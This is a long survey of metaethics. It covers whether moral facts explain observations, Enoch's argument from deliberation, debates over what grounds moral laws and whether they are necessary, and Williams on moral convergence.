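Sturgeon denies that Woodworth's being no damned good is a further fact beyond his traits. Woodworth was vain and indecisive, did not keep his commitments, and did not care what happened to the people he was supposed to help. Sturgeon holds that being no damned good consisted, in Woodworth's case, in having these traits, so someone who explains his conduct by them has explained it by a moral fact, just as someone who explains rust by the action of H2O has explained it by the action of water. A student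 at Pomona College suspected that this made Sturgeon's claim true by definition. The course's answer is that Sturgeon regards the claim as a discovery that could turn out to be mistaken, though it is hard for him to say how people make such discoveries.

Chemists can show what water consists of by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, but nobody has a comparable way to show that badness in a person consists of vanity and indifference. Members of a gang that admires ruthlessness could agree that Woodworth had these traits and still think he was right not to care about the settlers. Boyd's theory of reference would explain why the gang is mistaken, but then the reason to accept the moral explanation is that theory, not the story of Woodworth. Non-naturalists cannot give Sturgeon's answer, because they think moral facts are not natural facts.

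### The best defence of moral explanations

The second premise of the exclusion argument is open to doubt even if wrongness is not the same as pain caused for fun. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed glass flask until the flask cracks. A description of how certain molecules struck and broke the glass would explain the crack. But if those molecules had missed, others would have broken the glass soon afterwards, because the water was so hot. Unlike a list of collisions, the temperature explains why the flask was going to crack one way or another. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in *Program Explanation*, use this kind of idea to argue that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without producing it.

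Injustice might be relevant to revolts in the same way. Suppose a new tax sets off a revolt in one country, a flogging in another and a seizure of land in a third. The tax explains why the first revolt began when it did. The injustice of each regime may explain why people were going to revolt sooner or later, and may also be what the three countries have in common. Someone who knew only about the tax, the flogging and the land would miss this pattern.

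But injustice may not explain the pattern. In 1861 the slaveholding states of the American South went to war because they thought slavery was in danger, not because anyone had treated the slaveholders unjustly. Children often suffer injustice and almost never rebel. Whether a powerful group feels threatened or ill-treated seems to explain revolts better, and historians can establish this without deciding who is in the right. Railton could reply that he never expected injustice to cause unrest every time, and that disregarding people's interests is part of what makes a regime unjust. That may be so, but his explanation then relies, like Sturgeon's, on identifying a moral fact with a natural one.

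Neil Sinclair (2012) argues that expressivists can accept such explanations too. An expressivist who says that injustice caused a revolt can be picking out certain natural features of the regime while also expressing her opposition to them. If Sinclair is right, the usefulness of moral words in explanations cannot show that realists are right and expressivists wrong. Majors (2007), more optimistically, argues in *Moral explanation* that some explanations do need moral properties, and that even non-naturalists should be open to the idea that these properties cause things.

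### Leiter's rival explanations

In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, Leiter (2001) complains that philosophers have spent too long asking whether moral facts are relevant to explanations. Realists claim that we should believe in whatever the *best* explanation of our experience involves, so they need to show that moral facts belong in the best one. Leiter compares explanations by two standards from the philosopher Paul Thagard: how many kinds of fact a theory explains, and how few special assumptions it needs to do so.

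Leiter then compares moral facts with two other explanations of why people make moral judgments. The first is Freud's theory that children identify more strongly with their parents as they give up their early, intense attachment to them. They also turn inward the aggression they would have liked to direct at others, and this becomes conscience. The second is that natural selection favoured cooperation and altruism. Leiter thinks both theories have proved themselves on other subjects, whereas no serious empirical researcher uses moral facts to explain anything. So even if both theories failed to explain moral judgment, he doubts that the moral explanation would win by default.

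The part of Freud's theory that Leiter uses does little to help his case, since he admits that it is controversial, and many psychologists reject it. The evolutionary theory is more promising, but on its own it explains only why people tend to make moral judgments, not why the woman condemned these particular children. To explain that, we also have to mention the cat's pain, which a naturalist will say is part of the act's wrongness. Leiter's comparison is more damaging to non-naturalists, since neither theory requires a wrongness distinct from the pain.

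### Whether explanation is the right test

Realists can also reject the explanatory test. Thomas Nagel argued that if we believe only in what the best causal theory of the world requires, we assume from the start that there are no irreducible truths about what people ought to do. Dworkin made a similar objection. They are right that the test is not neutral, but if we exempt moral facts from it, we need another way to distinguish them from imaginary things such as goblins.

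Mathematics seems to offer a precedent for accepting moral facts even if they don't cause our observations, since numbers don't cause them either. Harman replies that scientists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe. For example, some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and some biologists think it matters that these numbers are prime. If a predator became common every 4 years, cicadas with a 12-year cycle could meet it every time they emerged, whereas cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 13 × 4 = 52 years. If the biologists are right, a fact about prime numbers helps explain the cicadas' life cycles. Harman thinks that no scientific explanation needs a purely moral assumption in this way.

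Geoffrey Sayre-McCord replied that scientists do need normative assumptions, because they cannot look for the best explanation unless some explanations really are better than others. His argument is close to Cuneo's about norms of evidence and has the same limitation, which is that a scientist can believe one theory of cicadas is better than another without believing that it is wrong to burn cats.

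Schechter finds a different reply promising. Our evidence might include simple truths of logic, arithmetic and morality as well as what we observe with our senses, and these truths would then not have to explain anything. For example, our evidence could include the fact that pointless cruelty is wrong, and we could infer the principles that best explain why. But a slave-owner may be just as sure that slavery is permissible. Schechter's proposal requires that this conviction is not part of the slave-owner's evidence, and people who disagree about slavery will also disagree about that.

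### Moral truths and deciding what to do

David Enoch accepts that we may not need irreducibly normative truths (non-natural truths about what people have reason to do) to explain anything. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he argues that we need them to deliberate, and that this is as good a reason to believe in them as needing them for explanation would be.

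Someone who takes one of many identical packets of cereal from a supermarket shelf is only picking. A student who is deciding between a career in law and one in philosophy is trying to get the answer right, and Enoch thinks this makes sense only if there is an answer to find. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, reports the argument in these steps:

1. If a project is one we cannot reasonably give up, and something is indispensable to it, we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
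2. Deliberating about what to do is such a project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberating.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch calls something indispensable to a project if, without it, we would lose much of our reason for engaging in the project. Usefulness alone is not enough. Scientists need sleep, for example, but sleep is not what makes science worth doing. He thinks science depends in this way on the assumption that whatever our best explanations include probably exists. We believe in electrons because our best current explanations happen to include them.

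The truths in this argument need not be moral, since the student may be thinking only about her own future. Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe a further argument Enoch gives for moral realism in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*. If two friends want to spend the evening together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should compromise or toss a coin. But if two researchers disagree about whether to use a slightly cheaper method that causes animals serious suffering, the one who objects should not agree to toss a coin. Enoch thinks this difference would be hard to explain if moral disagreements were only clashes of preference. Sepielli's review of Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* suggests a simpler explanation. In a dispute about whether to torture a stray dog, the dog's interests count too, so an impartial solution would already favour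 the dog.

It is also doubtful that people need to believe in such truths to deliberate. Schechter points out that someone can look for an answer without believing there is one, as long as she does not assume there isn't. Similarly, a man can search his house for his keys while suspecting he left them on a train.

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, describes planning a drive to Scotland on Christmas Day. Only petrol stations will be open, and their food is not very nice. He likes chicken and has some in the fridge that will go off, so he should make sandwiches. He uses "schmeliberation" for thinking that aims to satisfy the deep and lasting concerns people happen to have, without any belief in further truths about what they ought to care about. He argues that schmeliberation feels the same as deliberation and that people can do it well or badly. Someone who chooses a career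 badly may end up poor and miserable, and the difference between that and a good choice does not require irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch saw that if he builds a lot into the idea of deliberation, we can more easily imagine giving deliberation up, but if he builds in very little, people can deliberate without the truths he has in mind. Lenman's example challenges the third step of the argument. Enoch replies that when we deliberate, we know that our desires are only our desires, so we need a further reason to act on them. This seems right for someone wondering whether her ambition is worth pursuing, but less so for someone making sandwiches.

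### Need is not evidence

Many philosophers object to Enoch that people may need moral truths very badly without there being any. Similarly, a man lost in the desert will die unless there is water nearby. He has every reason to look for it, but his need does not make it any likelier that there is some.

McPherson and Plunkett give a more elaborate example in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*. Hallie believes she sounds exactly like Steve Perry, the singer from the band Journey, when she sings in the shower, although her friends have told her she doesn't. A demon tells her that it will torture every sentient being if she stops believing this. Hallie now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep her belief, but she has no more evidence for it than before. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that whatever justifies a belief, in the sense that matters here, must be connected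 in some way to the belief's truth.

They also imagine Sparky, an artificial intelligence that has the same sensory evidence as a woman named Sally and reasons about it in the same way, but cannot deliberate about what to do. Sparky and Sally seem equally justified in nearly everything they believe. Yet if the need to deliberate can justify a belief, Sally may have a justification that Sparky lacks.

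Enoch replies that science rests on the same kind of foundation. Scientists infer that a theory is probably true because it is the best explanation of what they observe. But we can imagine a world in which the best explanations are usually false, and any argument that our world is different would itself seem to rely on such an inference. Enoch thinks we are entitled to trust these inferences because we cannot reasonably give up trying to understand the world, and we could not understand it without them. If that justifies belief in electrons, he sees no reason why our need to deliberate should not justify belief in normative truths.

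Sepielli answers that inference to the best explanation deserves our trust because the world is friendly to explanation. This argument would be circular if it were meant to convince a complete sceptic, but Enoch's account does not try to convince one either. Nobody has given a similar reason to think that the world is friendly to deliberation. We can also discover when inference to the best explanation goes wrong. It led Le Verrier to both Neptune and Vulcan, and astronomers could look and see that Vulcan was not there. If there were no irreducibly normative truths, nothing that happened to the student after she chose between law and philosophy would reveal it.

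Worsnip finds another difference. People constantly use inference to the best explanation when they try to explain things, so the method is indispensable to explaining. But nobody decides what to do by reasoning that something must exist because deliberation presupposes it. At most, philosophers reason this way when they argue about moral realism, and people can easily do without such arguments.

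Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, thinks Worsnip sets the standard too high. On Kelley's view, Enoch needs to show only that we would have much less reason to deliberate if we gave up the beliefs a certain method supports, not that deliberation would be impossible without the method. But Kelley accepts McPherson and Plunkett's point about truth, and tries to repair the argument by connecting deliberation with inquiry. Someone trying to find out where lion's mane mushrooms are sold nearby may have to decide whether to visit the farmers' market, how to get there and what to do if an accident blocks the road. Kelley argues that, for creatures like us, deliberating is part of what it is to inquire successfully, and that inquiry aims at truth. If we could not deliberate without believing in irreducibly normative truths, that belief would have the connection with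 truth that Enoch's version of the argument lacked.

This is an improvement, because the demon's threat does not help Hallie find anything out. But a false belief can also help people discover truths. A scientist who is sure that her experiment will work may persevere longer and learn more than a doubtful colleague, even if the experiment fails. Kelley would reply that deliberation is part of inquiry, whereas confidence only helps with it. Even so, finding the mushrooms confirms what you believed about the market and the road, but not that you had an irreducible reason to look for them, since someone who merely wanted mushrooms would have found them in the same place.

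## What makes a law hold, and could it have been different?

Even if nobody needs moral laws to explain what people observe, such laws might explain why particular acts are wrong. Breaking a promise, for example, may be wrong because of a general law that people ought to keep their promises. Some critics object that something in the world makes gravitation a law, but nothing does the same for the law about promises.

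Robinson says that a moral principle has to do three things. First, it has to explain cases. Mark David Chapman's killing of John Lennon, for example, was wrong because killing is wrong. Second, it has to have consequences for cases that never arose. Robinson never promised to feed the next-door neighbours' cats while they are away and has no duty to do so, but a promise would have created one. Third, it has to connect promises with duties. When someone freely makes a promise, it is no accident that she then has a duty to keep it, and the principle seems to be the reason.

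Robinson argues that a mere regularity can do none of these things. Suppose that every coin in someone's pocket is a penny. That fact does not explain why any one of them is a penny, because each coin is part of what makes it true. As with Chen's pocket of silver coins, nothing follows about what other coins would have been if they had been in the pocket. And being in the pocket does not make a coin a penny. Similarly, if "killing is wrong" meant only that every killing happens to be wrong, it could not explain why killing Lennon was wrong.

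Robinson reserves the word "law" for generalizations, and so concludes that moral principles are not laws. In the more usual sense of "moral law", this means that a moral law must be more than a generalization.

### A summary of the moral facts

Supporters of the best-system account face a similar problem in physics, since they think laws are only generalizations in the best summary of everything that happens. Robinson considers a moral version of their account. We would start with all the particular moral facts, such as the fact that a certain lie was wrong or a certain rescue was right, and look for the system that best balances simplicity and information. "Killing is wrong" would be a moral law if it belonged to that system.

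David Lewis explained how such summaries could support claims about what would have happened. To work out how an extra planet would have moved, we imagine a world with that planet and our laws. On his account, the actual events determine the laws, which then determine what would have happened in other circumstances.

Robinson thinks this gets the order wrong for morality, where the principles should determine which acts are wrong and which would have been wrong in other circumstances. The rules of baseball work this way. The three-strike rule makes a batter with three strikes out, and it would have made the runner on first base out too if she had got a third strike before her hit. The rule is not a summary of past cases, even though a statistician could discover it by studying every batter who was ever out.

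A supporter of the best-system account can answer that physics seems to work like baseball too. People say that planets move in ellipses because of the law of gravitation, and Lewis's followers treat this as a loose way of talking. But they can do so because the planets and their paths are there to be summarized, whether or not any law governs them. A wrong act, however, is always wrong for some reason. Something has to make each act wrong before anyone can summarize the wrong acts, so the summary cannot be what makes them wrong.

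Perhaps a generalization can explain by describing real connections between promises and duties. Robinson replies that the connections themselves would then be the explanation, and would have a better claim than the generalization to be the moral principles. Robinson proposes that moral principles are dispositions, or powers. On this view, people have the power to bind themselves by promising, just as salt has a disposition to dissolve in water. Each person also has the power to place others under an obligation not to kill them.

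Frederick agrees that mere regularities explain nothing, but takes this to show that the best-system account is wrong about physics too. Robinson had overlooked another account of physical laws, which William Kneale and Karl Popper suggested. On their account, a law is a necessary relationship:

Necessarily, if anything is G, then it is H.

Like F = ma, a moral law can be stated as a necessary conditional: necessarily, if someone makes a promise and nothing prevents an obligation from arising, she has an obligation to keep it. This implies that Robinson would have had to feed the cats after promising to, and that the link between promise and duty is not an accident.

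Frederick also doubts that dispositions offer anything that laws do not. "Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water" seems to mean much the same as "Necessarily, if salt is in water and other things are equal, it dissolves". But it may not always be possible to translate a law into a disposition. Some philosophers think that conservation laws, such as conservation of energy, do not correspond to the disposition of any object. If they are right, laws are more basic than dispositions.

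This is a good reply to Robinson, whose argument gives no reason to treat moral laws differently from physical ones. But Frederick says only that a promise necessarily brings a duty with it, without explaining why. Lewis had made much the same complaint about a more detailed theory of physical law.

### Armstrong's relation and its moral counterpart

David Armstrong held that a physical law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. Being copper and conducting electricity are both universals, and Armstrong thought that the first necessitates the second. He wrote this as N(F, G), where F is being copper, G is conducting electricity and N is necessitation. If he is right, every piece of copper conducts electricity because of this single fact about two properties.

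The theory relies on a short inference:

1. Being copper necessitates conducting electricity.
2. This wire is copper.
3. So this wire conducts electricity.

Lewis thought the conclusion seems obvious only because of the word "necessitates". As Bhogal reports, Lewis said that N cannot create necessary connections by having the right name, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". N is a relation between two properties, and nothing else Armstrong says about it explains why a particular wire has to conduct.

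Bhogal suspects that Lewis's doubt comes from his belief that two separate things can always exist without each other, rather than from any special defect in N. On that view, no separate relation could guarantee how a wire behaves. Many philosophers do not share that belief and can accept N as basic, so the objection is far from decisive in physics.

Suppose that moral laws are like this, so that N holds between killing and wrongness, and between comforting people and rightness. A woman whose partner is in pain would then have to accept that if the facts about N were different, she should not comfort her partner. Bhogal thinks there is something morally wrong with this. Her partner's pain seems to be reason enough, and whether she should respond to it should not depend on an obscure relation between properties.

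Non-naturalists have had to answer similar complaints about moral properties. *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* (Van Doorn, 2023) quotes an example from Enoch. If a dog's pain lacked the non-natural property that makes human pain bad, it seems to follow that the dog's pain would not be bad. That sounds callous, but the non-naturalist can reply that the property simply is badness. Learning that a dog's pain lacks it would mean learning that the pain isn't bad, so the inference is not callous.

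Shamik Dasgupta objects to this answer. He argues that non-naturalists should show that a property gives people reasons before they call it "goodness". Similarly, a chemist would have to show that zinc behaves as oxygen does before identifying the two and concluding that animals breathe zinc. The objection resembles Lewis's complaint about the name "necessitation".

Bhogal points out that, whether or not Dasgupta's objection succeeds, the non-naturalist's answer is harder to give about N. N is supposed to connect killing with wrongness, and is not wrongness itself. Someone who says, "I see that this act will kill many people and save nobody, but I won't understand why it's wrong until I know that N holds between killing and wrongness," seems to have misunderstood what is wrong with killing. A good person would also refuse to do the act because of the deaths, without thinking about N.

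Part of what sounds wrong in these examples has nothing to do with N. "If there were no duty to relieve pain, I should not comfort my partner" also sounds cold, because it asks us to imagine that a loved one's pain does not matter. But a duty to relieve pain is a familiar moral idea, and it is clearly connected to comforting someone. Nobody has explained how N is connected to comforting someone, except by saying that N makes such acts right.

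### How a law might help make an act wrong

Enoch thinks that moral laws help make acts right or wrong. *How Principles Ground* (2019) begins with the claim that we ought to give much more to famine relief. This is so partly because starving people are suffering and donations would relieve their suffering. But Enoch thinks it is natural to include in the explanation the principle that we ought to relieve suffering when we can. The duty would then have two partial grounds, the natural facts and a moral law. Rosen (2017), in *What is a Moral Law?*, explores the same picture under the name of bridge-law non-naturalism.

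A legal case shows why philosophers disagree about this. A woman drives at 50 miles an hour where the limit is 30. Her driving is illegal because of her speed and also, it seems, because of the statute that set the limit. We could count the statute as part of what makes her driving illegal. We could also say that her speed alone makes it illegal, and that the statute explains why it does. The table shows how these two options apply to a broken promise, along with a third in which the moral law explains nothing.

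| Defender | What makes breaking the promise wrong | What the moral law does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enoch | The fact that it breaks a promise, together with the law | It is part of what makes the act wrong |
| Salinger | The fact that it breaks a promise | It explains why breaking a promise makes an act wrong |
| Berker | The fact that it breaks a promise | It sums up what makes each such act wrong |

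Berker argues in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles* that the first view fails however we state the law. Suppose the law is that if an act breaks a promise, this makes the act pro tanto wrong. Then, according to the law, breaking the promise is enough to make the act pro tanto wrong, and the law contributes nothing more.

Suppose instead that the law is only that, necessarily, any act that breaks a promise is pro tanto wrong. This means that the two things always go together, but not that one explains the other. Necessarily, any act that breaks a promise on a Tuesday is also pro tanto wrong, yet the day is no part of the reason. Berker's class handout *Meeting 8* (2021) adds an example about the direction of explanation. If utilitarianism is true, then necessarily an act is required if and only if it produces the most happiness. But nobody would explain why an act produces the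 most happiness by saying that it is required.

Enoch answers by distinguishing two kinds of grounding. In the moral sense, breaking the promise by itself makes the act wrong. In the metaphysical sense, the broken promise and the law together make it wrong. Berker finds it mysterious that the two kinds fit together so neatly. A woman's biological ancestors and the line of professors who taught her teachers can both be called her ancestors, but nobody would expect facts about one line to settle facts about the other. Enoch holds that moral grounding by its nature matches metaphysical grounding in the right way, and Berker replies that this describes the match without explaining it.

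Fogal and Risberg offer a simpler answer in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*. They point out that a full explanation can include something that is not a cause or a ground. If someone strikes a match and it lights, the laws of chemistry are not a further cause, but they still help to explain the flame. In the same way, breaking a promise could be the only thing about an act that makes it wrong, while a law connects the breaking of the promise to the wrongness. The driver did only one illegal thing, but her driving would have been legal without the statute. Berker's dilemma is convincing against the view that laws are extra grounds, but less so against the view that they connect grounds to what they ground.

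Salinger's view gives laws a role of this kind. The view also fits what we admire in people. A nurse who refuses to harm a patient because it would hurt him has responded to what makes the act wrong, even if she never thinks about a moral law. Bhogal agrees this is an advantage, but thinks the case of the woman with the suffering partner remains a problem. If a moral law explains why pain gives her a reason to help, whether she has that reason still depends on the law.

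Some non-naturalists respond to her case by denying that moral laws play any part in justifying what people do. Van Doorn argues that this reply undermines their own view. If natural facts were enough to make acts right or wrong, moral facts would no longer seem to be a distinct kind of fact. To avoid that result, many non-naturalists say that moral laws help determine which acts are wrong, but then the laws are also part of the reason those acts are wrong.

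#### Laws and other necessary generalizations

Anyone who gives moral laws a role must also say which moral generalizations are laws. Physics has the same problem with the gold and uranium spheres. Rosen takes moral laws to have the form "It is normatively necessary that whatever has a certain feature is wrong". But if all killing is necessarily wrong, then all killing on Tuesdays is just as necessarily wrong, so the generalization about Tuesdays has this form too.

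One of Rosen's proposals is that the nature of wrongness supplies a list of features that could make an act wrong, and that only generalizations about those features can be laws. Happening on a Tuesday is not on the list. *Meeting 8* gives a counterexample. Gertrude kills Hugo on a Tuesday, and not to save her own life. One moral theorist thinks that all killing is wrong, and another thinks that it is wrong unless necessary to save one's own life. Both are serious theories, so the list should include both "being a killing" and "being a killing that was not necessary to save one's own life".

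Suppose the stricter theorist is right. Then both generalizations are true, because if all killing is wrong, so is all killing that was not necessary for self-preservation. Rosen's proposal counts both as laws, so it implies that Gertrude's act is wrong for the second theorist's reason as well as the first's, even though we supposed that the second theorist was mistaken. This is a technical problem, and Rosen or someone else may solve it. Philosophers of physics have not agreed on how to distinguish laws from other truths either.

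#### Berker's summaries

Berker concludes that moral laws explain nothing. In his view, each act of breaking a promise is wrong because it breaks a promise, and the law merely summarizes these particular explanations. Lewis's account of physical laws is similar, except that his laws summarize what happens rather than explanations.

On this view, the particular explanations make moral laws hold, which directly answers the critic who says that nothing does. The view also avoids Robinson's objection about the pennies, since Berker does not expect a summary to explain anything. A philosopher can accept it without giving up non-naturalism. Non-naturalists usually want some basic moral fact that natural facts do not explain, and Berker suggests that this fact need not be a law. It might be the fact that what agony is like gives a person a reason to avoid it in future. But Berker's view makes it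 hard to understand why the particular explanations form a pattern that anyone can sum up.

### No moral difference without a natural one

Fogal and Risberg describe the pattern with the example of a good man called Matti. Suppose that another man, Folke, is exactly like Matti in every natural respect. He has the same thoughts and feelings, treats people in the same way and has lived through the same kinds of events. It seems impossible that Matti should be good and Folke not. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that there can be no moral difference without a natural difference. The usual formula is:

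□(∀F ∈ M)∀x[Fx → (∃G ∈ N)(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

M is the set of moral properties, N is the set of natural properties, and the box means "necessarily". In words, if anything has a moral property F, it also has some natural property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. G may be extremely complicated, and in Matti's case it could include everything about his character and past.

Naturalists can easily explain why two people who share all their natural properties must be equally good, since they think goodness is itself a natural property. Expressivists can say that moral judgments help people coordinate what they do, which would be impossible if people praised one act and condemned another exactly like it. But non-naturalists think that moral properties are distinct from natural ones, and distinct properties can usually vary separately. A red car and a blue one, for example, can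 be alike in every other way. Non-naturalists therefore need to explain why two people can't differ only in goodness.

On Berker's view, Matti's natural properties fully explain why he is good. Fogal and Risberg object that this is a fact about Matti, and nothing in it guarantees that the same properties would make Folke good. If moral laws are only summaries, the pattern would have to hold across every possible person with nothing to guarantee it. Berker could answer that explanations are general by nature, so whatever makes one man good must make any similar man good. This is plausible, but it is itself a general principle that does more than sum up particular cases, and Berker would have to explain why it holds.

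Fogal and Risberg prefer to explain supervenience with moral laws. On their view, whether an act is wrong depends on both its natural features and these laws. If the laws are the same in every possible world, two acts with the same natural features must have the same moral features. Scanlon explains supervenience similarly, with his "pure" truths about reasons.

Bhogal argues in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience* that this does not work as it stands. Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg with one-inch sides won't go into a round hole one inch across. The peg's diagonal is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 inches, so a rigid peg cannot fit. A list of every particle's position and every push the peg received would be mostly irrelevant, because the peg would not have gone in if someone had pushed it differently.

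Suppose utilitarianism is the true moral law. According to Bhogal, it is as irrelevant to supervenience as the particular pushes are to the peg, because if Ross's theory had been true instead, there would still have been no moral difference without a natural one. So if moral laws explain supervenience, they must do so through something they would have in common whichever theory was true. For instance, they would all connect natural features with moral ones, and none would mention Matti by name. But then we need to know why moral laws have to be like that, which Bhogal thinks is about as puzzling as supervenience was.

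The objection shows that the non-naturalists' explanation is incomplete, but perhaps not that they are worse off than physicists. Physical laws also apply in the same way to any two electrons that are alike, and it is hard to explain why there could not have been an exception for one of them. However, a physical law with such an exception seems strange to people, while a moral law that exempted Folke seems impossible.

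### Mass and charge change places

Fogal and Risberg's explanation also assumes that moral laws could not have been different. Most philosophers assume this about moral laws but not physical ones. They think that if utilitarianism is true, it is true in every possible world, but that Newton's laws could have been true instead of those of quantum physics. Bhogal finds this combination of views puzzling because the two kinds of law seem so alike. To find a reason to accept it, Bhogal considers why a minority of philosophers think that physical laws are necessary too.

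One reason comes from a thought experiment about mass and charge. If mass could have obeyed other laws, it seems that mass and charge could have swapped laws. Imagine a world where they have, and where everything that has mass in our world has charge instead, and vice versa. A bathroom scale there would show the same weight as in our world, though it would be responding to charge. Every experiment would give the same result in both worlds, so nobody could tell them apart.

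Many philosophers doubt that these are two different possible worlds, because nothing seems to distinguish mass from charge except what each does. They conclude that mass could not have obeyed other laws, because behaving as it does is part of being mass.

The moral counterpart is a world exactly like ours in every natural respect, except that rightness and wrongness are swapped. Kindness is wrong there and cruelty is right, but nobody could observe any difference. Bhogal thinks this gives only weak support to the view that moral laws are necessary. Rightness may have a fixed connection with what people have reason to do, whatever the moral laws are. It would then be more than a label, because people in the two worlds would have reason to do different things. This answers the objection about labels, but it makes the imagined world harder to believe in, since a torturer there would have every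 reason to continue even though his victim suffers exactly as he would here.

Another worry is that if a world could look just like ours but have the opposite moral laws, it is unclear how we know that we don't live in it. Rosen replies that philosophers who think moral laws are necessary face the same difficulty. A utilitarian and a Kantian may agree that the true moral law holds in every possible world, so that each thinks the other's law is impossible, but this doesn't show which of them is right.

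### What a good person would need to know

Bhogal finds a better reason for the usual view, that moral laws are necessary, in the example of the woman whose partner is suffering. If no separate moral law makes it right for her to comfort him, perhaps it is right because of what pain and comfort are. "Killing is wrong" would likewise follow from the nature of killing and of wrongness. Things have their natures necessarily, so the moral law would be necessary too.

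Those who think that laws follow from the nature of properties such as mass could reason the same way about physics, but Bhogal finds the reasoning less persuasive there. It may seem odd to think that mass does nothing without a law governing how bodies move, but believing this would not make anyone a worse person. In the moral case, the intuition rests on judgments about how a good person thinks, which Bhogal trusts more than intuitions about what mass could do by itself. Bhogal offers this as a possible motivation for the usual view, not a proof, and is unsure whether that view is true.

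If the natures of killing and wrongness are enough to explain why killing is wrong, it is hard to say how the view differs from naturalism. Bhogal accepts that it may not differ, and adds that naturalists can easily explain the usual combination of necessary moral laws and contingent physical laws. On their view the natural facts fix the moral facts, so the connection between them is necessary, whereas nobody thinks that facts about charge consist of facts about mass.

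The other difficulty is that this kind of necessity is weaker than what people usually mean when they say that killing had to be wrong. Even if mass must obey F = ma, bodies might have had, instead of mass, a similar property that obeys F = 2ma, and the world would then have looked very different. In the same way, even if wrongness by its nature applies to killing, some other possible world might contain no wrongness, only a similar property with different laws.

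### Could moral laws have been different?

Rosen takes seriously the idea that moral laws, like physical ones, could have been otherwise. The case starts from disagreement. If one person thinks killing in self-defence is wrong and another thinks it is permissible, at least one of them is mistaken, but neither seems confused about what wrongness is. According to Van Doorn, Rosen takes non-naturalists to hold that someone could know every natural fact and the nature of every moral property without knowing the laws that connect them.

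If that is right, it is unclear why those laws could not have been different. Logic does not rule out other moral laws, and on this view neither does the nature of wrongness. Many philosophers reason the same way about gravity. They think nothing in logic or in the nature of mass prevents the force from decreasing with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so they conclude that it could have done so. Rosen calls the view that moral laws are contingent "not insane", but does not claim to have proved it.

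Saying that moral laws could have been different, like saying that gravitation could have been, doesn't imply that they might fail tomorrow or that people could change them by voting. Rosen thinks that moral laws have their own kind of necessity, normative necessity, which is weaker than metaphysical necessity. On this view, slavery would still be wrong if it had survived everywhere on Earth, because we normally keep the laws fixed when we consider what would have happened. Supervenience would also hold among all the worlds that share our moral laws. Fogal and Risberg reply that Rosen must still explain why it holds among those worlds.

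Pekka Väyrynen objects that contingent moral laws would lack authority. If other worlds have other moral laws, why should anyone obey ours? Bhogal answers that making the laws necessary would not help. If it is arbitrary to obey a God who has no reason for his commands, it is just as arbitrary to obey a God who could not have commanded anything else. Bhogal seems right that a lack of alternatives does not by itself give moral laws their authority.

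Fogal and Risberg think that moral laws are even more secure than ordinary necessary truths. "Either it is raining or it is not" is true in every possible world, but in each world the weather makes it true. That seven is a prime number doesn't depend on what any world is like. Following the philosopher Kit Fine, they call truths like this transcendental, and they include the basic moral laws. They quote Ross, who thought the moral order as fundamental as the "spatial or numerical structure" that geometry and arithmetic describe. They admit that the term specifies what kind of necessity moral laws have but does not remove doubts about whether they have it.

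People react differently to physical and moral laws in fiction. Readers will accept a novel's world where objects fall upwards, but most will refuse to accept that torturing children for fun is right there. This refusal gives little support to the claim that moral laws hold in every possible world, because realists and expressivists can both explain it. A realist can take it as a sign that moral laws are necessary, while Blackburn's expressivist would expect it because readers bring their actual attitudes to the imagined torture.

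### Whether physical laws have an agreed ground

Philosophers have no generally accepted account of what makes physical laws hold. Lewis does not look for anything that makes them hold, Armstrong's proposed relation between universals is disputed, and Maudlin treats laws as basic. Yet critics who say that nothing makes moral laws hold usually assume that something does make physical laws hold.

Brian Ellis thinks that the natures of things determine how they behave, and that laws only describe this. He later apologized for having sometimes written that laws "govern" events, calling it "loose talk". His account also leaves open why the world contains things with these natures and not others. Every explanation of this kind seems to end with something unexplained, whether a law, a relation or the nature of mass, so a moral realist can end with "suffering is bad" without falling short of a standard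 that physicists meet.

Philosophers also disagree about what grounds physical laws, so critics can't single out moral laws for having no ground. But the two kinds of law still differ in whether people can agree that there is something for the law to explain. An engineer can use F = ma to design a lift without choosing between Lewis's, Armstrong's and Ellis's accounts of laws, because anyone can measure how the lift moves. A moral realist and an error theorist can agree on every physical fact about a beating and still disagree about whether there is any wrongness for a moral law to explain.

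## Would independent inquirers reach the same morality?

Engineers who have never met can measure the same lift and get the same result. If people who had never met also reached the same moral conclusions, they might all have discovered the same moral law. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that even worldwide moral agreement would not show this.

Williams asked what would explain agreement if it came about, so his argument does not depend on predicting that scientists will agree and moralists will not. Suppose laboratories in Lagos and Lima both measure the charge of the electron and get the same figure. The best explanation is that electrons have that charge and both teams measured it correctly. Nearly every country also uses the metric system, but governments adopted it because it made trade and science easier, not because they discovered that the metre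 is the true unit of length. On Williams's view, worldwide agreement on general moral principles would be more like the spread of the metre, because moral facts would not explain why everyone reached the same answer.

Hilary Putnam explains the idea behind this contrast in the Gifford Archives' *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Williams's "absolute conception" is a description of the world that any investigators might reach, however different from us. It would include mass and charge but not colour, because Martians with different eyes would have no use for the word "green". It would also explain how things look from particular points of view, just as a plan of a valley and the laws of optics explain why a woman at the bottom looks tiny to a man on a hilltop.

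Williams accepted that people have moral knowledge. Words such as "cruel" and "chaste" describe and evaluate at once, and the members of a traditional society may know which of them are chaste. Outsiders who don't share the society's concerns cannot use the word as its members do. Williams thought that such knowledge belongs to a local point of view, like the knowledge that grass is green. But human beings have much the same colour vision, whereas moral words serve the interests of particular communities, and people who realize this may lose confidence in those words.

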